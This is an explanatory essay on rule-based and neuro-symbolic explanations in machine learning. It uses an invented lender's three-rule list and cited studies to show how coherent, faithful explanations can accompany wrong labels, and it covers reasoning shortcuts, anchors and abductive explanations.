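# When rule-based explanations support wrong predictions, and what interpretability costs in accuracy

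## Rule-based explanations and the different ways they can be right

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to a category, called a label. For example, it may label an email as spam or not spam, a scan as healthy or diseased, or a borrower as likely or unlikely to repay. A rule-based explanation, or symbolic explanation, gives the reason for a label in the form "if these conditions hold, then this label". People can follow such explanations without knowing any machine learning, which is much of their appeal in lending, medicine and criminal justice. But a label can be wrong even when the reason given for it is clear and logically sound.

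An invented lender will serve as the example. It decides with three rules, reads them from the top, and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year, predict default.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has been in the current job for under a year and wants to borrow more than 40% of annual income, predict default.
3. Otherwise, predict repayment.

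Suppose a nurse applies to borrow half a year's salary. She has missed no payments, but she moved to a new hospital four months ago. Rule 2 applies, so the lender turns her down and explains that she has been in her current job for under a year and the loan is above 40% of her income. She would have repaid every instalment, so the list predicted "defaults" for someone whose true label was "repays".

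Nothing has malfunctioned. Suppose the lender tries the list on 1,000 past borrowers whose outcomes it knows:

| Rule | Borrowers it applies to | Coverage | Borrowers whose label is true | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 80 | 80% |
| 2 | 50 | 5% | 35 | 70% |
| 3 | 850 | 85% | 765 | 90% |

Coverage is the share of cases to which a rule applies, and precision is the share of those cases in which its label is true. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that match the true labels, is the sum of each rule's coverage times its precision: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.88. The list is therefore wrong about 120 borrowers in 1,000, and each of those 120 gets a reason as tidy as the other 880 do. (A real lender has only recorded labels, the ones in its files, which may themselves be wrong, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

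The list is also interpretable. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) define interpretability as how easily a person can understand a model's internal logic, and explainability as the ability to give reasons for a particular decision afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) doubts that one definition can fit every field. For tabular data, Rudin often treats sparsity as a useful measure, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The list's three short rules are well within that limit.

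### Coherence, faithfulness and correctness

An explanation is coherent if its stated conditions and rule lead logically to the predicted label, without contradiction. It is faithful if it describes how the model reached the prediction. The label is correct if it is true of the case. The nurse got a coherent and faithful explanation of an incorrect label.

People easily confuse coherence, faithfulness and correctness, partly because checking each one requires something different. Anyone who has the explanation can check its coherence. Checking faithfulness requires at least enough access to the model to run it on other inputs. Checking correctness requires facts about the nurse, and the lender's notice contains hardly any.

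Faithfulness is the hardest of these to measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, and proves that established measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One such measure, sufficiency, is how far the model's score for its predicted label falls when only the features named in the explanation are kept; a small fall is good. Another, comprehensiveness, is how far that score falls when only those features are removed; a large fall is good.

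Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give very different scores to the same explanation of the loan list's prediction. Suppose an applicant has three missed payments and also meets the conditions of rule 2. The list stops at rule 1 and predicts default, and the lender cites the missed payments. If we keep the missed payments and replace the applicant's other values with unremarkable ones, the prediction is still default, so the explanation gets a perfect score on sufficiency. If we remove only the missed payments, rule 2 applies and the prediction is still default, so the explanation scores zero on comprehensiveness, even though it described exactly how the list reached its original prediction.

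Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to the explanations themselves. On its own, a selection of important features can mean either that the label depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and which meaning applies depends only on how people use the explanation. Their analysis covers feature scores and feature selections. A rule is less ambiguous, because "if these conditions hold, then this label" is already a claim that the conditions are enough.

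*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models that explain their own answers, uses a plainer test. It counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The nurse's notice is a poor guide to the nurse herself, but it passes this test because an observer can use it to work out that the lender's list would have accepted her if she had asked for a third of her salary or waited another nine months.

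US lending law has the same requirement. A creditor that refuses a loan must give its principal reasons, and *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of that duty, requires them to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor must name the real factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. It need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The lender could therefore meet this duty of faithfulness by giving the nurse an accurate notice, even though its prediction about her was false. Shanklin and colleagues connect the duty with two purposes. It discourages discrimination, since a creditor free to cite any innocuous reason could hide a decision based on a protected characteristic, and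 it lets applicants see where they fell short and correct mistakes. The Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty to give reasons remains.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has made the separation between accurate decisions and accurate explanations a principle of explainable AI. NIST researchers Phillips and Przybocki (2020) wrote in *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* that the two kinds of accuracy "are independent". An explanation has to describe how the system reached its decision, even when that decision is wrong.

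*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, NIST's final report (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), is a little milder and calls explanation accuracy "a distinct concept from decision accuracy". Three of its principles require that a system supply reasons, that the intended audience understand them, and that they correctly reflect the system's process. The fourth, knowledge limits, comes closest to requiring correct output. It says that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. For example, a bird classifier given a blurry photograph should report that it found a bird but cannot identify the species. The loan list has no such provision, and the nurse's notice doesn't disclose that Rule 2 is wrong for three in ten of the people it applies to.

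The table below sorts examples by how good the explanation is and whether the label is true. The two examples about cars come from Phillips and Przybocki, and the others involve invented lenders.

| Explanation | Label true | Label false |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent and faithful | The lender cites rule 1 to refuse a borrower with three missed payments, who would have defaulted. | The lender cites rule 2 to refuse the nurse, who would have repaid. |
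| Coherent but unfaithful | A system labels an object a car, giving its size and four wheels as the reason. In fact it matched the object to a car in its training set. | A lender refuses a sound applicant because of a protected characteristic and cites a short time in the job. |
| Incoherent | A system labels an object a car because it has two legs and three wings. | A lender refuses a sound applicant and cites a spotless payment record as the reason. |

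The nurse's cell is the troublesome one because her explanation has the same form as the one given to the borrower who would have defaulted.

NIST's "independent" is best read as logical independence, meaning that neither kind of accuracy guarantees the other. Whether they go together in practice has to be measured, and it varies with the system. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) sorts the predictions of language models that also take images into a similar grid, according to whether the prediction and the rationale are each right. Fine-tuning on reasoning cut the share with both wrong from 21.8% to 5.9% in one comparison. But the difference in how often correct and incorrect predictions had valid rationales varied from model to model, so a valid rationale was not a dependable sign of a correct prediction.

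In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had three language models decide whether two database records describe the same thing. They measured faithfulness by deleting the features an explanation ranked highest and tracking how far performance fell. When separate software produced the explanations by altering inputs and observing the outputs, they were about equally faithful for right and wrong predictions. When the models explained themselves, two of the three also showed little difference, but Claude 4.6 Sonnet's explanations were far less faithful when its prediction was wrong, by about 0.47 on a measure where values close to 0 are best. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the gap to 0.09. Teofili and colleagues see no contradiction in a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction, and think it may be useful because it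 can show why the model erred.

### Where the rules come from

In the loan case, the explanation was faithful because the rules were the model. Phillips and colleagues call such models self-interpretable, meaning that a person can follow a case through the model and see the reason for the decision. Decision trees and lists of rules like the lender's are both self-interpretable. Rudin gives a real example from criminal justice, a list of three rules that predicts re-arrest from age and number of past crimes. It is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that is widely used in US courts and takes in more than 130 factors. The rule that applied to a defendant accurately describes how the model reached its prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

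People also fit rules to a trained model they cannot read, such as a large neural network. The rules form a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a more complex one, and its faithfulness is no longer guaranteed. Rudin points out that most models of re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an analyst who fits a rule to the outputs of such a model could end up with "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". The rule might have high fidelity, meaning that it matches the model's output in most cases, but it would misdescribe what the model computes.

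Coverage and precision can also change their meaning when the rules are about a model. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) studied a neural network that classifies sentences as positive or negative, together with software that scores how much each word contributed. In one sentence, "memorable" scored 0.48. The rule that any word more positive than "memorable" will score between 0.48 and 1 covers 1.6% of the words in the collection and holds for only 3.1% of those. To make it hold for 90%, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which is too broad to be informative. All these percentages concern the network's behaviour, not whether it classified the sentences correctly.

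In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network turns raw input into symbols, and explicit rules derive a label from them. If the lender's list got its facts from a network that reads scanned payslips, the network might misread a start date and output "four months in the job" for someone who has been there fourteen years. Rule 2 would then apply correctly to a false fact. A reader can inspect the steps from the facts to the label, but the step from the scan to the facts is as opaque as any other neural network.

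*Language Models with Rationality* (2023) describes a related design, in which a language model supplies both beliefs and rules to a program that checks them for contradictions. The program can sometimes overturn a false belief, but one that the model holds with high confidence may survive and lead to a wrong answer. *Entailer* (2022), a system that answers questions with chains of reasoning, produced a valid argument with a false premise, that as water decreases, plants are forced to grow closer together to conserve it. From this and the premise that a desert contains little water, it concluded that plants in a desert grow closer together.

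### Interpretability and accuracy

Ramachandram and colleagues call it "a common perception" that interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth, above all for structured data with meaningful features, and the size of any loss has to be measured. One reason to accept a loss is that explanations are meant to let people see errors. Ramachandram and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that errs in 2% of cases and gives no reasons, and a physician who errs in 15% and can explain every decision. They expect most people to hesitate over the tool. In 100 cases the physician makes 13 more errors, so to match the tool's accuracy, the people reading the explanations would have to correct 13 of the 15 errors and overturn no right decisions. That is plausible if wrong decisions tend to come with bad explanations. But the nurse's explanation is flawless,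 and a loan officer could not find the mistake by studying it. The officer needs a fact from outside the rules, such as that she has been a nurse for ten years and only changed employers. Readable rules do help with this, because the officer can see that they don't include such a fact. Rudin makes the same case about COMPAS, which does not use the seriousness of the current crime. With a transparent model, the judge could see the omission directly. But somebody still has to know the missing fact and realise that it matters.

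## How a sound chain of rules ends in a wrong label

Suppose again that a neural network extracts the lender's facts from scanned payslips, and a program applies the three rules to those facts. Months later an employee records whether the borrower repaid, and the lender compares the prediction with that record. Even if there is a mistake at any of these steps, the lender can still name a rule, point to facts that meet its conditions, and derive the label.

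### The rule has exceptions

Most useful rules have exceptions. If a rule covers 500 people at 92% precision, its label is right for 460 of them and wrong for the other 40, who are exceptions like the nurse. All 500 get the same explanation, because the explanation consists of the rule's conditions, which they all meet.

The lender could try to separate the exceptions by adding a condition. Suppose 50 of the 500 people have spent more than five years in the same profession, and 30 of the 40 errors are among them. A new rule that gives these 50 people the opposite label will be right about 30 of them and wrong about 20. The old rule keeps 450 cases and 10 errors, so its precision rises to 97.8%. But total errors fall only from 40 to 30, and 20 people who used to get the right label now get the wrong one. The lender can also add this condition only if it asked about professions. If two applicants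 look identical in its files, and one repays while the other defaults, any rule will be wrong about one of them.

Rules learned from real data can have many exceptions. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, trained rule sets on public datasets with Orange, a widely used data-mining program. Excluding those that did worse than guessing, the rule sets averaged 71% accuracy on test data and 70% on the data they were trained on. Since they did no better on the training data, poor generalization does not explain the errors. Exceptions to the rules do, although some of the errors may come from conflicts between rules.

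### The network misreads a fact

CLEVR is a collection of pictures of simple objects, with questions about them. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, list the objects in each picture. An ordinary program then worked out the answer from the list.

One question was about the material of a green cylinder the same size as a yellow metal cube. To answer it, a program has to find the cube, look up its size, find the green cylinder of that size, and report the material listed for it. Gemini had listed the cylinder as rubber, so the program returned "rubber" when the right answer was "metal". Stein and colleagues note that the material was hard to tell from the picture. The program's steps were all correct, and anyone who read them without looking at the picture would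 have agreed with the answer.

The more facts a label depends on, the more chances there are for one of them to be wrong. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, tested systems that add handwritten digits. A neural network read the digits, and a program written in Scallop, a language for combining neural networks with logical rules, added them. The systems got 98.6% of sums right with two digits, 97.8% with three, and between 96.3% and 96.8% with five. The program always adds correctly, but misread digits are enough to explain this decline. If a network reads each digit correctly 99.3% of the time, and its errors are independent and don't cancel out, the sum will be right for 0.993² = 98.6% of pairs, 0.993³ = 97.9% of triples and 0.993⁵ = 96.5% of groups of five.

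Some misreadings don't affect the answer. Stein and colleagues trained a system with Scallop that, in another CLEVR picture, listed a large blue sphere as small. The answer was still right because the program happened not to use the sphere.

### The learned rule reflects a quirk of the data

A rule can fit every case in the training data and still be wrong. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has to learn whether the sum of two digits is odd. Its training pairs happen to include every combination of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one.

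This rule fits all of that data: if the first digit is odd and the second is even, the sum is odd; otherwise the sum is even. Given a 4 and a 3, a system with this rule would answer "even" and explain that the first digit was not odd. The learned formula in Marconato and colleagues' example gives −1 for the missing kind of pair, which is an obvious error, but the if-then rule gives an ordinary label.

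Exceptions lower a rule's measured precision, so the lender can find out that Rule 2 is wrong for three people in ten. Measured precision does not reveal a quirk in the training data. The rule about odd and even digits is 100% precise on every pair in that data, and testing it on more data with the same gap would not expose the problem. Somebody has to notice that the rule makes no sense, as doctors could when a model learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk for patients with pneumonia.

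The network that supplies the facts can also learn quirks of its training data. Stein and colleagues added 3% random noise to images, which were still legible. Systems trained on a single dataset lost 21 percentage points of accuracy on one task and 11 on another. Systems that used a general-purpose model to read the images lost 6 points on each.

### Two rules apply and disagree

The lender's rules are ordered, so the first one that applies determines the label. Many programs learn unordered sets of rules instead. Suppose the lender drops the order and adds a rule that homeowners repay. If the nurse owns a flat, Rule 2 predicts that she will default and the new rule predicts that she will repay. The software has to resolve the conflict, perhaps by preferring the rule with the higher precision, and the lender will have a coherent explanation for whichever label it picks.

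Siala and colleagues study this problem under the name of negative overlap. Two rules overlap negatively if they predict different labels and at least one possible case meets the conditions of both. One of their examples includes these two rules:

- If salary is above 0, size is not 140, age is above 10, colour is blue and weight is above 80, predict 1.
- If size is above 120 and weight is below 85, predict 0.

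A blue case with a salary, an age of 30, a size of 130 and a weight of 82 meets both sets of conditions. A rule requiring a weight above 90 could never conflict with the rule requiring a weight below 85.

Looking for such clashes by hand is tedious, so Siala and colleagues turn the search into a logic problem. Let L₁ and L₂ be the conditions of the two rules, and let B be background knowledge, such as the fact that in this example only people aged 18 or over have a salary. The rules overlap exactly when B, L₁ and L₂ can all be true together. Siala and colleagues check this with a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true, which they run once for each pair of rules with different labels.

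They use the same method to find redundancy. A whole rule is redundant if other rules with the same label already cover all its cases. A single condition can be redundant in two ways:

- *Local redundancy* means that the condition follows from the rest of the rule and the background knowledge. "Age is above 10" is locally redundant in the example, because anyone with a salary is at least 18.
- *Global redundancy* means that the condition does exclude some cases from the rule, but other rules give those cases the same label anyway. "Size is not 140" is globally redundant, because the example has another rule that predicts 1 for any case with a salary and a size of 140.

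Removing a redundant condition changes no labels when the rules do not conflict, so redundancy is a defect of the explanation. A reader who sees "age is above 10" among the reasons may think that age made a difference. Negative overlap is more serious because a rule's conditions may not be enough for its label, since another case may meet the same conditions and get the opposite label. Siala and colleagues prove that a rule's conditions are enough if it has no negative overlap with any other rule. If the rule set also has no redundancy, the rule contains no unnecessary conditions, and a person can read a minimal explanation directly from it. Otherwise, finding a minimal explanation may be too hard by hand.

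Rule sets from widely used tools fall well short of this. Orange's rule sets had 175 rules on average, and about 50% of the pairs of rules with different labels overlapped. The figure was 99% for Boomer, which learns large collections of rules and adds up their votes.

These percentages overstate how often rules clash in practice, because the solver looks for possible cases, including some that may never occur. Short rules about different features will nearly always overlap, since almost any combination of, say, missed payments and home ownership is possible. Overlap also doesn't necessarily make a model inaccurate. Boomer's rule sets averaged 95% accuracy on their test data. Boomer is designed to have overlapping rules vote on a label, so no single rule explains the result.

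Decision trees avoid negative overlap because each case follows exactly one path from the top of the tree to a label, but they often contain redundant conditions. Siala and colleagues trained 196 classification trees with scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Their analysis ran out of time on 21 trees, and each of the other 175 had at least one globally redundant condition. On average, about a third of the conditions in those 175 trees were globally redundant. Trees from a commercial program that searches for the best possible tree had less redundancy. Among those that had any, about 10% of the conditions were redundant.

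### The recorded label is wrong

The last step is to compare the prediction with the recorded label, which may itself be wrong. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, found such a case while testing the Deep Concept Reasoner, an early system that uses neural networks to generate a new rule for each case and then applies that rule to the facts. One test used XOR, a logical operation on two facts that gives 1 if exactly one of them is true and 0 otherwise. In one test case both facts were false, and the system's rule was that the label is 0 if neither fact is true. The recorded label was 1, so the prediction counted as an error. The prediction was right by the definition of XOR, and Barbiero and colleagues had found a mistake in how they generated their data.

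Barbiero and colleagues also list four errors from a test called Trigonometry, in which each case has three facts. In three of the four, the system classified the first fact as false and the other two as true, and produced the rule that this combination gives 1, but the recorded label was 0. Here they attribute the errors to the system, which had got the facts wrong. Because it builds its rules from its own representation of the facts, the rules were wrong too.

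The XOR and Trigonometry explanations look equally good. Barbiero and colleagues could tell them apart because they knew the true rules behind both tests. A lender does not know the true rules for repayment. If its files show that a borrower defaulted but its rules predicted repayment, it would need other evidence, such as a bank statement, to find out which is wrong. Any large set of records is likely to contain some mistakes. If 2% of the records are wrong, a flawless set of rules will score 98%, and the explanation for each of its apparent errors will be correct.

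People could sometimes reasonably disagree about whether the model or the label is wrong. Stein and colleagues show a row of five handwritten digits in which the first four are 8, 0, 3 and 7. The last looks more like a 1, but the dataset labels it a 2. Gemini read it as a 1, so the program added the digits up to 19, and the answer was marked wrong. The system trained with Scallop read it as a 2 and got the expected 20, but Stein and colleagues suspect that the system had memorised the image.

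### Right labels from wrong facts

A neuro-symbolic system can also fail in the opposite way, by reaching the right label from facts that are false. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. It arises because developers usually train these systems on labels alone. Having people mark every pedestrian and traffic light in thousands of images is expensive, so the network's concept of "pedestrian" is learned only from whether the system's final labels are correct.

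The formal definition compares true facts with the facts that the network outputs. Let g be the true facts of a case, let α(g) be the facts that the network outputs for it, and let β be the function that applies the rules to a set of facts and returns a label. Leaving aside networks that hedge between several answers, α is a reasoning shortcut if it meets three conditions:

- α(g) differs from g for at least one possible g.
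- The network is capable of learning α.
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination of facts g that occurs in the training data.

XOR is the smallest example. Suppose a system receives two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and must output 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. Its network classifies every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

| True digits | Digits the network outputs | XOR of the true digits | XOR of the network's digits |
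|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system gets every label right even though its network misreads every digit. If the images show a 0 and a 1, the system explains that the first is a 1, the second is a 0, and they differ. The logic is sound and the label is correct, but both digits are misread. More training would not help, because the table already contains every possible case and the system labels them all correctly, which leaves no error to train on.

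Marconato and colleagues count how many shortcuts this task allows. If the network looks at both images at once, it gets every label right as long as it reads matching pairs as matching and differing pairs as differing. It has two ways to do this for each of the four possible inputs, which makes 16 combinations. One is the intended reading, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the same network has to read each image separately, there are only four ways to read a digit: correctly, flipped, always as 0, or always as 1. Always giving the same digit would make every pair match and get half the labels wrong, so flipping is the only shortcut left.

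Whether the network learns the digits correctly also depends on the rules. If the task is to add the digits instead, flipping them turns 0 + 0 into 1 + 1, which gives 2 rather than 0, so training favors reading the digits correctly.

The same thing can happen in a self-driving car. Suppose the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and its network reports a red light whenever either is present. If there is a pedestrian in the road and no traffic light, the car correctly stops, but the explanation is a red light. Pedestrians and red lights both lead to the label "stop", so training only on "stop" and "go" will not teach the network to tell them apart.

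Marconato and colleagues say that it is hard to gauge how common shortcuts are in real applications, but researchers have found them in many benchmarks. Stein and colleagues looked at questions that their Scallop-trained system answered correctly and the Gemini-based system got wrong. The trained system had the right facts in only 14% of these cases on CLEVR, 16% on a leaf identification task, where human raters judged the facts, and none on a task about family relationships. Stein and colleagues chose cases in which a shortcut was especially likely to show up, so these are not overall rates.

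### When a shortcut leads to wrong labels

A shortcut does not harm the labels as long as the rules stay the same and new cases contain only combinations of facts that occurred in training. Marconato and colleagues accept that a shortcut is then not a problem for someone who wants only accurate labels. The labels can go wrong when the rules change or a new case contains a combination that did not occur in training.

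New rules can distinguish between facts that the old rules treated alike. Suppose engineers put the car's network into an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The network mislabels a pedestrian as a red light. The ambulance's rules allow it to proceed, so it keeps driving towards the pedestrian. Its explanation, that this is an emergency and the only obstacle is a red light, is coherent.

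New combinations of facts can have the same effect even if the rules do not change. Suppose a system learns to add digits from just two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Its network could learn to read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. It would still get both examples right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. But given a 2 and a 5, it would compute 4 + 6 and answer 10 instead of 7. Here, more data does solve the problem. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training examples leaves only one way to read each digit. The first sum determines the 5, the 5 then determines the 4 and the 3, and the 3 determines the 2.

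Marconato and colleagues review many remedies. The table covers the main ones.

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Train the network on the facts as well as the labels | People to mark the facts in the training data | To rule out every shortcut, people may have to mark every combination of facts |
| Give the network a few labelled examples of each fact | A small set of good examples | The examples of each fact must resemble one another and differ from the rest |
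| Train on a second task that uses the same facts | Labels for the second task | A badly chosen task leaves some shortcuts open |
| Add rules that tell similar facts apart | Expert knowledge, and training cases in which the new rules matter | Some rules, such as those of addition, leave nothing to add |
| Have the network read each object separately | A way to isolate the objects | It does not stop the network from flipping 0 and 1 |
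| Require that a second network can rebuild the input from the facts | The extra network, and facts that look different from one another | It does not stop the network from swapping two facts |

For the car, an engineer could add the rule that a red and a green light never appear together. A network that reports a red light for every pedestrian would then break the rule whenever a pedestrian steps out at a green light. For the addition example, a second task could be to multiply the digits. This rules out reading 4 and 5 as 3 and 6, because 3 × 6 is not 20, but a network that swapped 4 and 5 would still pass.

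Labelling the facts is the most direct remedy. In the experiments that Marconato and colleagues summarise, it removed the shortcuts from digit addition and from two tasks with simple shapes. Researchers have tried four remedies on driving images, including labelling the facts, but none removed every shortcut.

Another approach is to leave the shortcut in place and warn people about it. A method called bears trains a small group of networks, usually five to ten, to get the labels right in different ways. One might report pedestrians as red lights and another might do the reverse, while all of them give the same output for green lights. People should distrust the facts on which the networks' outputs differ, and finding these requires no labeled facts. If people can label a few facts, they can start with these.

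### What a visible trace can repair

Supporters of neuro-symbolic systems have a good reply to much of this. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) argue in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that when a system shows its facts and rules, people can trace how it produced a prediction and from which facts, correct any errors, and possibly use the corrections to train the network not to repeat them.

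Someone who knows that the cylinder is metal can easily repair the CLEVR mistake by changing "rubber" to "metal" in the list of objects and running the program again. Similarly, if the lender's network reads fourteen years in a job as four months, an employee can check the payslip and correct the figure. Rule 2 then no longer applies, and if the applicant has no missed payments, the program moves on to Rule 3 and predicts repayment. If a neural network went straight from the scan to a label, the employee would have no figure to correct.

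A visible trace can also reveal problems that accuracy does not show. Richards and colleagues tested systems on Pathfinder, a task of deciding from a small image whether a path connects two dots. An ordinary neural network and the neuro-symbolic systems all scored about 73%. The researchers then plotted the facts that the neuro-symbolic systems had used and found that the systems were switching a single dot on or off in the same part of every image, wherever the real dots were. Tiny, deliberate changes to the images removed 97% to 99% of these systems' accuracy, compared with 71% for the ordinary network.

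But a person can correct a fact only if they can tell that it is wrong. Marra and colleagues acknowledge that the trace does not show how the network arrived at the facts. The person therefore has to check them against the input, which is sometimes impossible. When Stein and colleagues asked people to check the texture of leaves in photographs, the raters agreed with one another barely more often than expected by chance.

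Even when people can check every fact, this kind of correction repairs only one of the five failures.

| Failure | What a reader of the trace finds | Does it help to correct a fact and rerun the rules? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule has exceptions | True facts and a reasonable rule | No | A relevant fact that the rules leave out |
| The network misreads a fact | A false fact | Yes, if someone can check it | A network that reads more accurately |
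| The rule reflects a quirk of the data | True facts and a strange rule | No | Someone who knows the subject and can rewrite the rule |
| Two rules disagree | One rule, unless the software lists every rule that applied | No | A better way to break ties |
| The recorded label is wrong | True facts and a correct rule | No, the prediction is already right | A correction to the record |

The trace is still useful for some of the others. A strange rule is much easier to spot in writing than in a neural network, and rewriting it fixes every future case. Software that lists all the rules that applied would let a loan officer see that the nurse's case was a close call.

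Correction can also be harder in systems that generate their own rules. In the Trigonometry errors, the Deep Concept Reasoner generated a rule to match the facts it had misread. If a person corrects one of those facts, the case no longer meets the rule's conditions, and the system needs a new rule before it can give an answer.

With reasoning shortcuts, correcting a fact may leave the prediction unchanged or even make it wrong. If someone corrects "red light" to "pedestrian", the car still stops. In the XOR example, suppose the network reads images of a 0 and a 1 as 1 and 0. The label is right, but if a person corrects only the first digit, the system has two 0s and the label becomes wrong. The person has to correct both digits to get the right label back.

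Even with a full set of true facts, a program may fail to reach the answer if its rules are incomplete. In one of the family-relationship questions that Stein and colleagues tested, the Gemini-based system extracted the facts correctly, but the program lacked the rules to deduce the answer from them. The system trained with Scallop produced a false fact, that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and got the answer right.

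## Rules fitted to explain another model

Suppose the lender replaces the three rules that made its decisions with a neural network that nobody can read, then fits new rules to the network so that it can still give applicants reasons. An analyst runs the network on past applications, records its predictions, and searches for rules that reproduce them. The search ignores who repaid. If the network predicts that the nurse will default, a rule that predicts she will repay counts as mistaken, even though she repaid.

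An analyst who wants rules to describe a network can reasonably fit them to the network's outputs. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, distinguish structure in a model from structure in the world. A rule fitted to a lending network, for example, can be true of the network and false of borrowers. Fitted rules are usually scored by fidelity, the share of cases in which they give the same output as the model.

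*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists accuracy among the standard measures of how well a surrogate matches a model, and cites work that calculates fidelity against either the model's predictions or the true labels. Readers therefore can't always tell from the terms alone what the researchers compared the rules with, and have to check.

### Anchors

Some methods explain one prediction at a time. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced, looks for a few conditions that are almost enough to fix the model's output. Let f(x) be the model's prediction for a case x, and let A be a set of conditions that x meets. The program makes altered versions of x, called z, that still meet A. The conditions form an anchor if

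P(f(z) = f(x) | A(z)) ≥ 0.95.

This probability is the rule's precision, measured against the model. In one example, a network classified "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor was the presence of the words "not" and "bad". If the program keeps those two words and replaces the others with similar ones, the network's output almost always stays positive.

The search builds the rule up from nothing:

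1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every case.
2. Make longer candidates by adding one condition that is true of x.
3. Run the model on altered cases that meet each candidate's conditions, and count how often the prediction stays the same. Spend most runs on the leading candidates and their closest rivals.
4. If a candidate's precision is above 0.95 with high statistical confidence, save it, unless an earlier anchor has higher coverage.
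5. Keep the ten most precise candidates and return to step 2. Stop when no candidate could have higher coverage than the saved anchor.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students, who had to predict a model's output for new cases and could answer "I don't know". An answer counted as right if it matched the model's output, even if the model was wrong. For a model that predicts income from census data, 55% of the students' answers were right before they saw any explanations, 100% after one anchor, and 87% after two. The students also became more cautious, making predictions for 43% of cases after one anchor, compared with 80% before.

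Another of their examples involves a system that answers questions about a picture of a dog. It answers "dog" when asked what animal is in the picture, and the anchor is the single word "What". It also answers "dog" when asked "What floor is featured in this picture?" The anchor is precise because the system keeps giving the same answer, even when that answer is absurd.

### Abductive explanations

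Unlike an anchor, an abductive explanation cannot have exceptions. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) proposed finding a set S of feature values from a case x that guarantees the model's prediction f(x). Every possible case x′ that shares the values in S has f(x′) = f(x), and removing any value from S would break the guarantee. Checking this requires access to the model itself. Their program translates the model into logical constraints so that a solver can search all possible cases for a counterexample.

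The basic algorithm starts with all the values of x and tries to delete each one in turn. If the remaining values still guarantee the prediction, the value goes for good. If not, it goes back. The lender's original list is simple enough to do this by hand for the nurse, who has no missed payments, has been in her job for four months, and wants to borrow 50% of her income:

- *Delete the missed payments.* With two or more, Rule 1 would predict default. With fewer, Rule 2 would. The prediction cannot change, so this value goes.
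- *Delete the time in the job.* A longer time could lead to Rule 3, which predicts repayment, so this value goes back.
- *Delete the size of the loan.* A smaller loan could also lead to Rule 3, so this value goes back too.

The explanation is a proof that the model predicts default for any possible applicant with four months in the job and a loan of 50% of income. The prediction is still wrong for the nurse, who would have repaid.

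The explanation can depend on the order in which the program tries to delete values. For example, the applicant with three missed payments also meets the conditions of Rule 2. If the program tries to delete the missed payments first, it is left with the time in the job and the size of the loan. If it tries them last, it is left with the missed payments alone. It can't delete another value from either explanation, but only the second is the smallest possible. Finding a smallest explanation is much harder in general, since it can take exponentially many checks, whereas the deletion algorithm needs one per value.

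The longer explanation also leaves out the missed payments, even though the list stopped at Rule 1 and never reached Rule 2. So a proof about a model's output may not describe how the model produced it.

In a later paper, *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), the same researchers used a solver to check anchors. One model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor was that the animal had no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset met all four conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian. The abductive explanation for the pit viper was that the animal had a backbone, a tail, no feathers, no milk, no fins and no legs. On two of the five datasets, more than 99% of anchors had at least one exception, and on two others more than 80% did. These exceptions are consistent with the 95% threshold, which doesn't guarantee that an anchor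 always holds, and the solver counts combinations of values that may never occur in practice.

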